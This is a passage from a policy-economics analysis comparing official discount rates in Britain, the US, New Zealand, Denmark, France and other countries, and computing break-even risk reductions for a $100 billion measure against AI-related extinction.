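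Bond yields are the most concrete of these checks. In June 2026, inflation-protected British government bonds yielded 1.7% over ten years and 2.0% to 2.2% over fifteen to forty years. Yields had been far below the Green Book's risk-free rate for years, which the reviewers attribute to particular forces in financial markets, including the Bank of England's bond purchases. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists published in November 2026, one participant contrasted the new 3% rate with a yield of about 5% on five-year government bonds. The inflation-protected yields are the better comparison because ordinary bond yields include compensation for inflation, which the Green Book rate excludes.

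OMB's 2023 estimate of the risk-free rate was also 2.0%, though it came from a thirty-year average of yields. The two agencies gave different advice on what to add for risk.

### The 1% for risk

In their review, Freeman and Groom kept the letter L and its value of 1% but changed what it stands for. HM Treasury had used L as an allowance for catastrophe, which creates a separate problem when the project is meant to prevent one. They treat it as a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy.

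An older argument, the Arrow-Lind theorem, held that governments could ignore such risk because they spread every project's gains and losses over millions of taxpayers. Freeman and Groom think the evidence now makes this hard to support. Spreading losses helps when one bridge fails, but not when a recession reduces the benefits of every bridge at once.

Estimates of the premium vary widely. The standard model, which treats risk as uncertainty about national consumption, gives a figure close to zero, or 0.3% to 0.5% if it allows for rare disasters. Financial market data suggest 1.9%, given that British shares return about 5 points a year more than safe bonds, the average public project has a beta of 0.4 to 0.5, and the government can bear risk somewhat more cheaply than private investors. The survey responses pointed to about 1%, and most guidance in comparable countries falls between 0% and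 2%. Freeman and Groom settled on 1%.

That judgment affects the benchmark more than the reform does. At a premium of 1%, the threshold is 1 in 59,000. With the rest of their schedule unchanged, it would be 1 in 70,000 at 0.5% and 1 in 45,000 at 1.9%.

The reviewers accept that in theory each project should have its own premium, and many of the experts they consulted pressed for this. They decided against it for now because Britain has little good evidence on the betas of public projects, and because officials in countries with such a system have used it unevenly. They make an exception for social insurance projects, which bring the most benefit when society is doing worst, and propose a much lower rate for them.

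They also want HM Treasury to stop testing results at alternative discount rates, including the existing test with pure time preference set to zero. They think a present value should express the government's single best judgment of social welfare, and that fairness between generations should be discussed separately, using undiscounted figures for each year. A single rate stops departments from choosing the one that suits them, but the ranges in the table above are wide, and a minister who saw only one result would not know that.

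### Why the rates still fall, but less

The old schedule came from models fitted to historical US interest rates. Freeman and Groom fitted theirs to British consumption from 1830 to 2025, which produced a flatter schedule.

Their explanation for falling rates uses the averaging of discount factors described earlier, but with uncertainty about growth instead of interest rates. If good and bad years came at random, they would largely cancel out over a century, giving little reason to use a lower rate for year 100 than for year 10. The British record looks much like this, since growth varies too little, and one year's growth affects the next too little, to justify much of a decline. Rates fall substantially only if the economy might move to a different long-run growth path and stay there.

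Suppose growth will be either 1.5% or 0.5% forever, with equal odds. With pure time preference at 0.5% and μ at 1.25, the Ramsey rule gives 2.4% in the fast-growth case and 1.1% in the slow-growth case. Averaging the two discount factors gives a rate of 1.7% for the first year and 1.4% for year 100, because by then most of the remaining value comes from the slow-growth case.

Many of the survey's respondents expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. That would lower the discount rate by about 0.6 percentage points even if there were no uncertainty about growth. In Freeman and Groom's model, which allows for even slower growth, the rate falls by 0.75 points over a hundred years and little more after that. They therefore propose 3.0% for years 1 to 30, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125.

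For years beyond 125, they offer no standard rate and call for a direct analysis of welfare. An error in the rate compounds over time. If the correct rate is 2.5% and an analyst uses 3%, the discount factor is about 5% too low for year 10 and about 46% too low for year 125.

Advanced AI might make growth much faster than anything in the two centuries of consumption used to estimate the schedule, which contains no scenario of explosive growth. Such a scenario would raise the rate through the wealth effect, but it would add little to the average for distant years, for the same reason that the fast-growth case adds little in the example above. The reviewers would exclude projects large enough to affect the economy's growth rate from the standard schedule.

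### What HM Treasury has adopted

HM Treasury reissued the Green Book on 28 October 2026 with a changed approach to discounting. It published a 19-page response to the review the same day, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026).

The University of York (2026) reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Chancellor John Healey confirmed the 3% headline rate in the Budget, and the government promised to review the rate every five years. The university mentions other amendments but does not name them, so the rates of 2.5% and 2.25% for later years are best treated as the reviewers' proposals, which HM Treasury may not have adopted.

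The answer does not depend much on that. Even if HM Treasury had changed only the first thirty years and kept the 3.0% and 2.5% rates for later years, the discounted life-years would rise from 29.8 to 32.8, compared with 34.7 under the reviewers' full schedule.

### The benchmark at British rates

The table applies the British schedules to the same case as before, with 340 million people, $500,000 per life-year and a measure that costs $100 billion today.

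| Schedule | Discounted life-years | Break-even, catastrophe now | Break-even, catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3.5%, no end date, for comparison | 28.6 | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 2003–2018 schedule, falling to 1%, no end date | 31.3 | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 2018–2026 schedule, to year 125 | 29.8 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 3% for 30 years, then the old 3.0% and 2.5%, to year 125 | 32.8 | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
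| Freeman and Groom's standard schedule, to year 125 | 34.7 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 34,000 |

Under the full proposal, the measure's required cut in the risk of an immediate catastrophe is about 14% smaller than before the reform. Of the 4.9 discounted life-years that the proposal adds, 1.2 come from the first 30 years, 2.3 from years 31 to 75 and 1.4 from years 76 to 125. For a catastrophe 20 years away, the required cut falls by more, 21%, because the two schedules differ most in the years after that point. Applying the 2.25% rate forever, instead of stopping at year 125, would lower the threshold for an immediate catastrophe slightly further, to 1 in 62,000.

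The proposed British threshold is close to the 1 in 57,000 that American agencies get from their 3% rate. OMB's 2023 schedule was more favorable to preventing a catastrophe, with a threshold of 1 in 83,000, mainly because OMB added nothing for risk.

The length of the appraisal period can matter more than the discount rate. Over HM Treasury's standard 10 years for a regulation, each person has 8.3 discounted life-years at 3.5% and 8.5 at 3%, so the threshold moves only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 14,500. A 10-year appraisal would count the life-years lost in the first decade after an extinction and ignore all later losses. A department proposing an AI safety law on these grounds would therefore have a clear case for a longer period, and getting one would lower the threshold by about 75%.

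### What a British life-year is worth

The benchmark uses American numbers. A British analyst would count about 69 million people and take the value of a life-year from the Green Book. In the 2022 edition, HM Treasury valued a quality-adjusted life-year (one year of life in full health) at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, that is about $93,000, less than a fifth of the benchmark's $500,000.

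One year of the country's continued existence is then worth 69 million × £70,000 = £4.8 trillion, a little over one and a half times Britain's annual output. Under the schedule in force until October 2026, extinction would cost 29.8 times that, or £144 trillion. A measure that costs £75 billion, about $100 billion, would break even if it cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.052 percentage points, or 1 in 1,900.

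| Schedule, counting to year 125 | Life-year at £70,000 | Life-year at £375,000 ($500,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2026 schedule | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 10,300 |
| 3% for 30 years, then the old rates | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 11,300 |
| Freeman and Groom's standard schedule | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 12,000 |

The reviewers' schedule multiplies the value of preventing the catastrophe by less than 1.2. Replacing the British value of a life-year with one the size of the American value multiplies it by 5.4. No change in the discount rate could raise it that much within HM Treasury's 125-year limit, because even with no discounting the analyst would count 125 life-years, only 4.2 times the old total.

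The gap does not come from the benchmark's round numbers. Forty years at £70,000 each come to £2.1 million when discounted at the separate 1.5% rate that the Green Book has used for health. The UK's Department for Transport uses a similar value for preventing a road death, somewhat over £2 million. The US Department of Transportation uses more than $13 million, about four times as much.

Income explains part of the gap. Output per person is about 60% higher in the United States, and richer people pay more for safety. After adjusting for income, the American life-year value is still more than three times the British one, and much of that difference probably reflects how officials obtained the two values. The British road-safety figure goes back to surveys in the 1990s that asked people what they would pay to reduce small risks. American agencies rely mostly on the extra wages that workers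 earn in dangerous jobs. Both methods have known weaknesses, since people struggle to answer questions about tiny probabilities, and workers may misjudge the dangers of their jobs or have little choice about taking them. The comparison gives no reason to think that British people care only a third as much about their safety as Americans with the same income.

Even updating the £70,000 value of a life-year for inflation changes the threshold more than the reform does. British prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020–21, and raising the value to match moves the old-schedule threshold from 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 2,400. Adopting the reviewers' whole schedule instead moves it to 1 in 2,200.

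Population accounts for the rest of the difference from the American result. A £75 billion program would cost about £1,090 per British resident, compared with $294 per American in the benchmark. If Britain spent the same amount per person, the program would cost about £15 billion, and the threshold under the old schedule would be 1 in 9,500.

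## Other governments' rates, compared on one case

New Zealand's Treasury uses two discount rates, 8% for commercial proposals and 2% for the rest. These span most of the range that rich countries use. In June 2026 Freeman and Groom published a survey of the guidance in eleven countries alongside their British review. The rates below for Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden come from that survey, as do New Zealand's rates for distant years. Applying each country's rate to the benchmark case of 340 million people, $500,000 per life-year and a $100 billion measure isolates the effect of discounting.

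### High rates based on the return on capital

Australia, Canada and New Zealand each have a discount rate of 7% or 8% that represents what the money would have earned in other investments. Canada's dates from 2022, New Zealand's from 2024 and Australia's from 2025.

At New Zealand's 8%, one place in the population is worth 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 discounted life-years. Each year of the country's existence is worth $170 trillion, so immediate extinction would cost 12.5 × $170 trillion, or about $2.1 quadrillion. Dividing $100 billion by that gives a break-even probability of 0.0047%, or 1 in 21,000. If the catastrophe is 20 years away, the loss is multiplied by the year-20 discount factor of 0.21, and the required cut in risk rises to 0.022%, or 1 in 4,600.

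Australia lowers its 7% discount rate in steps, to 5.4% after year 30 and eventually to 3.7% after year 300. The lower rates add only 0.6 discounted life-years to the 14.3 that a constant 7% gives, because by year 30 a life-year already counts for just 13% of a present one.

Probably none of the three governments would use its high rate for a measure against extinction. Canada uses 3% for health and environmental goods, and Australia uses 4% for goods that have no market, which presumably include survival. *Social discount rate*, from the New Zealand research institute Motu, lists office buildings as a typical commercial proposal, and better water quality and work on juvenile offending as non-commercial ones. An AI safety program that earned no revenue would be more like the non-commercial proposals.

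Until October 2024, New Zealand's Treasury discounted projects at 5%, a rate that allowed for the cost of both debt and equity, according to Croaking Cassandra's *Bad advice on public sector discount rates* (2025), a post on a blog that opposes the change. NZAE's *Social opportunity cost vs. social rate of time preference* explains that the Treasury kept its cost-of-capital method for commercial projects, switched to time preference for the others, and expects to review both rates every three years. The change came partly from a 2021 recommendation by the country's environmental watchdog, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment (2024), who praised the outcome. Finance minister Nicola Willis told the NZ Herald that the lower rate would encourage projects with larger long-term benefits.

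The non-commercial rate is 2% for the first 30 years, 1.5% up to year 100 and 1% after that. It gives 65.7 discounted life-years and a threshold of 1 in 112,000, compared with 1 in 34,000 at the old 5% rate. Whether an official classifies the project as commercial or non-commercial changes the threshold by a factor of five, or by a factor of 18 if the catastrophe is 20 years away.

Croaking Cassandra (2025) complained that the New Zealand Treasury's circular doesn't justify such different rates, and that officials had ignored how often the country's public projects run over budget or fail. The first complaint is fair, since taxpayers fund both kinds of project and the money has the same alternative uses. But overruns and failures, like crowded-out investment, are a reason to mark up a program's cost, not to discount its benefits more heavily. HM Treasury made a similar adjustment through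 the rate in 1980, when it had departments use 7% instead of 5% to offset their optimism about their own projects, but it dropped the extra 2 points two years later.

### Low single rates

Sweden's guidance from 2026 uses the same inputs as HM Treasury did until October 2026, but keeps the rate at 3.5% for all years instead of lowering it over time. The benchmark therefore has 1 ÷ 0.035 = 28.6 discounted life-years, an extinction costs about $4.9 quadrillion, and the $100 billion measure breaks even at 0.0021%, or 1 in 49,000. Canada's 3% rate, which is based on time preference, gives a break-even probability of 1 in 57,000.

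Germany's rate is much lower, at 1.2%, and it is the only one in the survey that includes inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the real rate is about −0.8%. A life-year in the next century would then be worth more than one today, and the sum over all future years would have no finite value. The German government also matches the rate to the length of the project and uses other rates for transport and environmental effects, so 1.2% can't sensibly be applied over centuries. The table below therefore omits Germany.

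The European Commission has no row either, because its most recent confirmed rates date from 2018. That year it recommended 5% for the poorer member states that receive cohesion funding and 3% for the others, according to the Danish finance ministry's answer to parliament, *Svar på Finansudvalgets spørgsmål nr. 416* (Finansministeriet, 2018). The Ramsey rule gives some basis for this difference, since poorer countries can expect to grow faster while they catch up.

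### Declining schedules

Denmark's finance ministry discounts at 3.5% up to year 35, 2.5% from year 36 to year 70, and 1.5% after that. It set these rates in January 2021, and they still appear in its June 2026 list of official values (Finansministeriet, *Nøgletalskatalog*).

The benchmark calculation has three steps. The first 35 years contribute 20.0 discounted life-years, and the discount factor falls to 0.300 by the end of them. The next 35 years, discounted at 2.5%, would be worth 23.1 discounted life-years if they started now. They start in year 36, so they contribute 23.1 × 0.300 = 6.9. By year 70 the discount factor is 0.126. An endless stream discounted at 1.5% would be worth 66.7 if it started now, so the remaining years contribute 66.7 × 0.126 = 8.4. The total is 35.4 discounted life-years, which makes the cost of extinction about $6.0 quadrillion and the threshold 1 in 60,000.

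If Denmark held its rate constant at 3.5%, its break-even probability would be 1 in 49,000, the same as Sweden's. Finansministeriet's *Dokumentationsnotat* (2021) divides each rate into a risk-free part and a premium for risk that the state cannot diversify away. The risk-free part falls from 2% to 1.75% and then 1.5%, while the premium falls from 1.5% to 0.75% and then to zero. If the ministry had lowered only the risk-free part and kept the premium at 1.5%, the total would be 29.5 discounted life-years, barely above the Swedish figure. Most of what Denmark's declining schedule adds to the value of preventing extinction comes from the ministry's judgment that the risk premium should fall to zero over 70 years.

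Norway's premium also falls over time, from 1.5% to 1% to zero. The full rate is 4% up to year 40, 3% up to year 75 and 2% after that. In his slides *Hvilke føringer har staten for utredning og samfunnsøkonomiske analyser?*, Hirsch (2023), an official in the Norwegian finance ministry, traced the 4% to a 2021 circular. Wammen gave the same rates for the first two periods in *FIU Alm.del*, his reply to the Danish parliament as finance minister. The Norwegian schedule yields 28.0 discounted life-years and a threshold of 1 in 48,000.

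Ireland's 2019 schedule has more steps than the others. It starts at 4% and reaches 1.5% only after year 275. By then a life-year counts for less than a thousandth of a present one, and all the years after 275 together add 0.05 life-years to Ireland's discounted total of 26.9.

The Dutch government's central rate, set in 2025, is 2.8% for 35 years and 1.8% afterwards. Because the rate falls early, the fall has a much larger effect, and the years after year 35 contribute 21.1 of the 43.3 discounted life-years. The threshold is 1 in 74,000. The Dutch guidance also has a low variant (2.2%, then 1.4%) and a high one (4.2%, then 2.7%), which give thresholds of 1 in 98,000 and 1 in 46,000.

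### A rate that depends on the project

France has a formula instead of a single rate. French law requires a socio-economic evaluation for civil investments that receive more than €20 million from the state, and an independent second opinion above €100 million. Gostner and Ni (2023), in *Guide de l’évaluation socioéconomique des investissements publics*, set out the rate that analysts should use from 2021 to 2070:

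discount rate = 1.2% + β × 2%

The 1.2% is the risk-free rate, and 2% is the premium for a project exactly as risky as the economy. β, the project's beta, measures how strongly its benefits vary with output per person, so with a β of 1, a 1% shortfall in output per person reduces the benefits by 1%. The provisional values for transport run from 1.1 for urban passengers to 1.7 for long-distance travel, giving rates of 3.4% to 4.6%. If β is unknown, analysts assume it is 1 and use 3.2%. France Stratégie (2025) still applied that rate to the official value of avoided carbon emissions, which rises by 3.2% a year until 2060.

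An analyst applying the benchmark must first choose β. If β is 1 and the 3.2% rate continues forever, there are 1 ÷ 0.032 = 31.3 discounted life-years, extinction costs $5.3 quadrillion, and the threshold is 1 in 53,000. If β is zero, the rate is 1.2%, there are 83.3 discounted life-years, extinction costs $14.2 quadrillion, and the threshold is 1 in 142,000.

French officials have disagreed about β before. According to a note from the environment ministry, an earlier recommendation within the ministry assumed a β of zero. Most analysts applied a uniform 4.5%, the rate that the 2013 version of the formula gives for a β of 1. The expert committee behind the 2021 revision criticized this practice because it ignored how health investments pay off over long periods and in bad times. A measure against extinction also works like insurance, which is a reason to give it a β below 1.

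The choice of β matters less than it appears to from the two thresholds, because the French method also assumes that expected benefits grow at a rate that depends on β. They grow by 1.6% a year with a β of 1 and don't grow with a β of zero. Including that growth moves the threshold at a β of 1 from 1 in 53,000 to 1 in 108,000, much nearer to the 1 in 142,000 for a β of zero. The comparison below uses the French figure without growth, because the other countries' figures here hold the value of a life-year constant.

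### The governments compared

HM Treasury tells British analysts to stop counting at year 125, so the British rows stop there. The French formula has no published rates after 2070, and OMB's 2023 schedule has none after 2172. Nothing suggests that either government thought later lives were worthless, so this comparison applies the last published rate to all later years.

The choice matters for France, where counting life-years only up to 2070 would reduce them from 31.3 to 23.4 and move the threshold from 1 in 53,000 to 1 in 40,000. With a β of zero, more than half of the value lies after 2070. The French committee discussed a rate of 0.6% + β × 2.5% for 2071 to 2170, according to its minutes, *CR réunion du 15.05.2023* (Comité d'experts ESE, 2023). It is unconfirmed whether the government adopted this rate, but at a β of 1 it comes to 3.1% and leaves the threshold almost unchanged.

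| Government and date of guidance | Rate | Discounted life-years | Break-even, catastrophe now | Break-even, catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, commercial (2024) | 8% | 12.5 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 4,600 |
| United States (2003 text, in force) and Canada (2022), higher rate | 7% | 14.3 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Australia (2025), main schedule | 7%, falling to 3.7% | 14.9 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 7,300 |
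| Australia (2025), non-market goods | 4% | 25.0 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Ireland (2019) | 4%, falling to 1.5% | 26.9 | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Norway (2021) | 4%, 3%, 2% | 28.0 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Sweden (2026) | 3.5% | 28.6 | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| United Kingdom, until October 2026 | 3.5%, 3%, 2.5% | 29.8 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| France (2021), β of 1 | 3.2% | 31.3 | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 28,000 |
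| United Kingdom, 3% with the later rates unchanged | 3%, 3%, 2.5% | 32.8 | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| United States (2003 text, in force) and Canada (2022), lower rate | 3% | 33.3 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| United Kingdom, reviewers' full proposal (2026) | 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% | 34.7 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Denmark (2021) | 3.5%, 2.5%, 1.5% | 35.4 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| Netherlands (2025), central | 2.8%, 1.8% | 43.3 | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
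| United States (2023 text, revoked) | 2%, falling to 1.1% | 56.4 | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 68,000 |
| New Zealand, non-commercial (2024) | 2%, 1.5%, 1% | 65.7 | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 84,000 |

Apart from those based on discount rates of 7% and 8%, most of the official thresholds for an immediate catastrophe are close together. They differ by a factor of 1.6 between Ireland and the Netherlands, which is small compared with the uncertainty about whether any particular program reduces the risk of extinction at all.

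Across the full range of defensible rates, from a constant 7% to a constant 1%, the threshold falls by a factor of seven, from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 170,000. Delay widens this gap, as it did the one between 7% and 2%. For a catastrophe 20 years away, the thresholds are 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 139,000, a factor of 22. For one 50 years away, the factor is about 125. Governments that disagree about the rate can therefore roughly agree about a danger expected this decade but be far apart on one expected in the 2070s.

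Governments that nearly agree on discounting can also have different thresholds because they value a life-year differently. Denmark's finance ministry values it at 1.7 million kroner, about $265,000 at 6.4 kroner to the dollar. The British figure is about $93,000. If those two values replace the benchmark's $500,000, the threshold is 1 in 32,000 at Danish rates and 1 in 11,000 at the rates the British reviewers proposed. Discounting accounts for 2% of the gap between those thresholds.

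### Why neighbors with similar economies differ

Preventing extinction is worth a quarter more at Denmark's current discount rates than at Norway's, though both countries set their rates in 2021. Almost all of the difference comes from a cut Denmark made that January. Its finance ministry took half a percentage point off every rate because it had lowered its long-run forecast for the nominal yield on ten-year government bonds from 4.5% to 4%. Before the cut, Denmark's rates were 4%, 3% and 2%, the same as Norway's, but each step down came five years earlier. On the benchmark, the old Danish schedule gives 28.6 discounted life-years and the Norwegian one gives 28.0.

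The Danish ministry projected a real yield on government bonds of 0.5% for the first 35 years. It nevertheless set the risk-free part of the discount rate at 2%, in line with its longer-run forecast, because it wanted a simple rate that would not need frequent changes. Using 0.5% for those years would have lowered the Danish threshold from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 86,000.

Economic differences between countries don't reliably produce different discount rates either. The Danish ministry expects long-run growth in output per person of 1.1% a year, while Freeman and Groom assume 1.5% growth in consumption per person for Britain. With μ at 1.25, that gap should make the Danish rate about half a percentage point lower, but both countries ended up with a risk-free rate of 2%.

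The Ramsey rule allows a wide range of rates, partly because no economic statistic can settle how much less a person's welfare should count if they live later. The Danish ministry took values for pure time preference from 0.1% to 3%, inferred a μ of about 1¼ from how steeply Danish income tax rises, and got rates between roughly 1¼% and 4¼%. It also cited a Norwegian expert committee that in 2012 listed suggested rates from 1.4% to 8%. On the benchmark, the Norwegian range gives break-even probabilities from 1 in 121,000 to 1 in 21,000, a slightly wider spread than in the whole table. Ireland's higher rate comes partly from setting pure time preference at 1%, twice the British figure.

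The French committee wanted a low risk-free rate, because real interest rates had fallen, and a high risk premium, because shocks such as Covid had made large losses seem more likely. The standard formula cannot produce both. It sets the premium equal to γ × σ², where γ is society's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of yearly growth. With γ at 2, a premium of 2% requires a variance of 1%, but the variance in French data since 1820 is only 0.37%, which gives a premium of about 0.75%. The committee therefore added a probability of rare disasters, defined as falls of more than 10% in output per person, which brought the model to eight parameters. Its members also held a vote before it announced the rate.

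Methods change within countries too. In 1985 France's planning agency used a rate of 8%, adding 2 points to the estimated 6% return on industrial capital to keep public projects from displacing better private ones. It kept that rate for about twenty years, until auditors in 2003 blamed it for the rejection of many long-lived transport projects. In 1990 the Danish finance ministry recommended either 7% or 3%, depending on which system of prices an analyst used, according to Finansministeriet's *Svar på Finansudvalgets spørgsmål nr. 314* (2016).

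Freeman and Groom doubt that countries differ because some have thought harder about discounting than others, and say that particular individuals have had a large influence on each country's practice. The Danish ministry says that nobody can observe the social discount rate directly and that there is no single correct way to set it. Creedy and Passi's *Public Sector Discount Rates* compared the cost-of-capital and time-preference approaches for the New Zealand Treasury in 2017. It found no completely objective way to choose a rate, according to Scoop's *New Working Papers on Discount Rates and Income Taxation*. Bond yields and growth forecasts make 15% indefensible, but choosing between 2% and 4% is a policy decision.

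Officials also use the rate mainly to rank projects against each other. Freeman and Groom note that British departments spend from budgets fixed in advance, so a lower discount rate moves long-lived projects up the list without giving departments more money. The Danish ministry even accepts that a project with a negative present value at the official rate may sometimes be worth doing. A Dutch threshold of 1 in 74,000 and an Irish one of 1 in 46,000 therefore do not show that the Dutch government is more willing to pay for protection against AI. The lower Dutch rate also favors flood defenses and other investments with distant benefits, and an AI safety program would have to compete with them for the same money.

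## How a rising value of life offsets the discount rate

The comparison of governments used the same value for a life-year, $500,000, today, in 2060 and in 2150. This constant value is hard to reconcile with discounting. Governments discount partly because they expect later generations to be richer, and richer people pay more to reduce their risk of dying. If the value of a life-year rises over time, the rise cancels part, and sometimes all, of the discount.

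### The effective rate

Let r be the discount rate, h the yearly growth in the value of a life-year, and V its value today. A life-year in year t will be worth V × (1 + h)^t when it arrives. Its present value is

V × (1 + h)^t / (1 + r)^t

An analyst gets the same number by holding V constant and discounting at a lower rate, the effective rate:

effective rate = (1 + discount rate) / (1 + growth in the value of life) − 1

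At a 3% discount rate and 1.5% growth, the effective rate is 1.03 ÷ 1.015 − 1, or about 1.5%. Subtracting the growth rate from the discount rate gives nearly the same answer when both are small. Discounted life-years are still 1 divided by the effective rate. The table applies 1.5% growth to the benchmark case at constant discount rates.

| Discount rate | Effective rate | Discounted life-years, constant value | Discounted life-years, value growing 1.5% | Break-even, constant value | Break-even, value growing 1.5% |
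|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5.4% | 14.3 | 18.5 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 3% | 1.5% | 33.3 | 67.7 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 115,000 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 50 | 203 | 1 in 85,000 | 1 in 345,000 |

At a 3% discount rate, accounting for growth in the value of life doubles the value of preventing extinction. Cutting the official rate from 3% to 2% while holding the value of life constant raises it by only 50%. Including that growth therefore probably matters more than choosing between the two rates.

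Growth in the value of life also makes the choice of discount rate matter more. The break-even thresholds at 7% and 2% differ by a factor of 3.5 if the value of life is constant and by a factor of 11 if it grows. If the growth rate equals or exceeds the discount rate, distant life-years count for at least as much as present ones, and their sum over an endless future is infinite.

### How fast American officials let the value grow

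The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) raises its value of a statistical life every year. It starts from a research review that gave values from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013, with a midpoint of $9.0 million. HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) explains how to update such figures. Inflation and higher real earnings have raised the values by about 55% since 2013, according to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*. The central figure for 2026 is $14.1 million.

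HHS projects that the value of life will grow a further 1.117% a year, net of inflation, which takes the central figure to $15.6 million by 2035. That rate is the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for growth in real earnings per worker from 2026 to 2056. HHS applies it to the value of life by assuming an income elasticity of 1.0, meaning that the value of life rises by 1% when income rises by 1%.

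At a 3% discount rate, annual growth of 1.117% in the value of life gives an effective rate of 1.9%, 53.7 discounted life-years and a benchmark threshold of 1 in 91,000. These figures assume that the growth rate from a thirty-year forecast continues forever.

The same growth in the value of life would have had a larger effect under the declining schedule that OMB published in 2023 and has since revoked. It would have raised the total of discounted life-years through 2172, when the schedule ended, from 49 to 88. The official rate was 1.1% from 2164, slightly below the growth in the value of life, so the present value of a future life-year would have stopped falling. Each later year would have added about 0.43 of a present life-year to the total for as long as humanity lasted.

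HHS uses an elasticity of 1.0, but estimates vary. Comparisons among American workers tend to give values of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Economists who tracked the extra pay for dangerous work over several decades found higher values, some above 1.5. At a 3% discount rate and with HHS's earnings forecast, the benchmark threshold is 1 in 70,000 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 1 in 131,000 with an elasticity of 1.5.

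Uncertainty about the starting value of life is even larger. HHS's low and high estimates for 2026 are $6.6 million and $21.5 million, and switching between them changes any threshold by a factor of 3.3, compared with 2.3 for switching between discount rates of 7% and 3%.

### A life-year that costs more at a higher discount rate

HHS derives the value of a life-year by dividing the value of a statistical life by the discounted life-years that a 40-year-old has left. Kearsley puts that person's remaining life expectancy at 40.7 years, which discounts to 23.1 years at a 3% rate and 13.7 at 7%. The $14.1 million value of a statistical life therefore comes to $611,000 per life-year at 3% and $1,030,000 at 7%.

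For people alive today, the discount rate then cancels out, because multiplying the value of a life-year at each rate by the discounted years remaining at that rate gives $14.1 million in both cases. If everyone is treated as a 40-year-old, 340 million deaths are valued at $4.8 quadrillion at either rate, and the $100 billion measure breaks even at 1 in 48,000. The rate affects only the value of later generations. If they are included and the value of a life-year is held constant over time, the break-even probability is 1 in 69,000 at 3% and 1 in 50,000 at 7%, a ratio of 1.4. The benchmark's ratio was 2.3 because its fixed $500,000 per life-year implied that a life was worth $11.6 million at 3% and only $6.9 million at 7%.

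This offset does not reduce the effect of delay. If the catastrophe is 20 years away, the break-even probability is 1 in 38,000 at a 3% discount rate and 1 in 13,000 at 7%, about three times as high.

HHS's method is also odd when applied to people not yet born. Dividing makes sense for spreading an observed total over one person's remaining years, but it makes a year of life for someone born in 2100 worth 69% more if officials discount at 7% instead of 3%, although nothing about that person has changed.

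HHS tells analysts to raise the $611,000 by 1.117% for each later year. For a 40-year-old who would die today, the remaining years then add up to about $17 million, not the $14.1 million the analysts started with. To keep the total at $14.1 million, the first year has to be worth about $500,000. The benchmark uses that figure, so the threshold of 1 in 91,000 is consistent with the $14.1 million total. Using $611,000 with growth gives 1 in 112,000.

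### Britain's separate rate for health

HM Treasury reached a similar result by lowering the discount rate. Before the 2026 reform, its guidance used a rate of 1.5% instead of 3.5% for risks to life and health. The lower rate leaves out the 2% wealth effect, because a year of healthy life presumably means as much to people who have become richer.

The health rate falls in proportion to the standard one. It is 1.5% for the first 30 years, 1.29% for years 31 to 75 and 1.07% for years 76 to 125, after which benefits are not counted. These rates give 59.6 discounted life-years, twice the 29.8 from the standard schedule. With British values for population and life-years, the break-even probability for a £75 billion measure falls from 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 3,800. A department could reasonably use the health rate for a measure against extinction, since the benefit is lives saved.

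Health economists have other reasons to treat health differently from money. In the discussion that York Health Economics Consortium published, Hayden Holmes pointed out that people cannot save or trade health, and that many would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier in old age. His argument is about how people spread health over one lifetime, so it only loosely supports a low rate between generations.

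Freeman and Groom regard the separate rate as "not strictly incorrect" but needlessly complicated. They propose that analysts convert each year's health effects into money, using a value that rises over time, and then discount them at the same rate as everything else. HM Treasury had already taken this approach to environmental effects. Its *Environmental Discount Rate Review* (2021) rejected a lower rate for them as an imprecise way to allow for growing scarcity, and favored raising their values over time instead.

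The reviewers say that the switch makes no material difference if health values grow by 2% a year under the old guidance. The arithmetic supports this, because a 3.5% discount rate with 2% growth gives an effective rate of 1.47% (1.035 ÷ 1.02 − 1). But the reviewers also recommend a 3% standard rate, which with 2% growth gives an effective rate of 0.98%. The next table shows the effect on the benchmark, counting to year 125.

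| Treatment of life-years | Discounted life-years | Break-even, catastrophe now |
|---|---|---|
| Health rate: 1.5%, 1.29%, 1.07% | 59.6 | 1 in 101,000 |
| Reviewers' standard schedule, constant value | 34.7 | 1 in 59,000 |
| Reviewers' standard schedule, value growing 1.5% | 64.7 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Reviewers' standard schedule, value growing 2% | 84.1 | 1 in 143,000 |

If the value of life grows at 1.5%, the reviewers' forecast for consumption growth, the result is roughly the old health rate. Growth of 2% implies an income elasticity of about 1.3. Freeman and Groom consider 2% an acceptable default but want HM Treasury to estimate the elasticity properly.

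The recommendations that ministers accepted may include dropping the health rate, but this is unconfirmed. If ministers dropped the rate and departments left health values flat, discounted life-years would fall by 42%, even though the reform is meant to give more weight to the future.

### If AI makes the economy grow very fast

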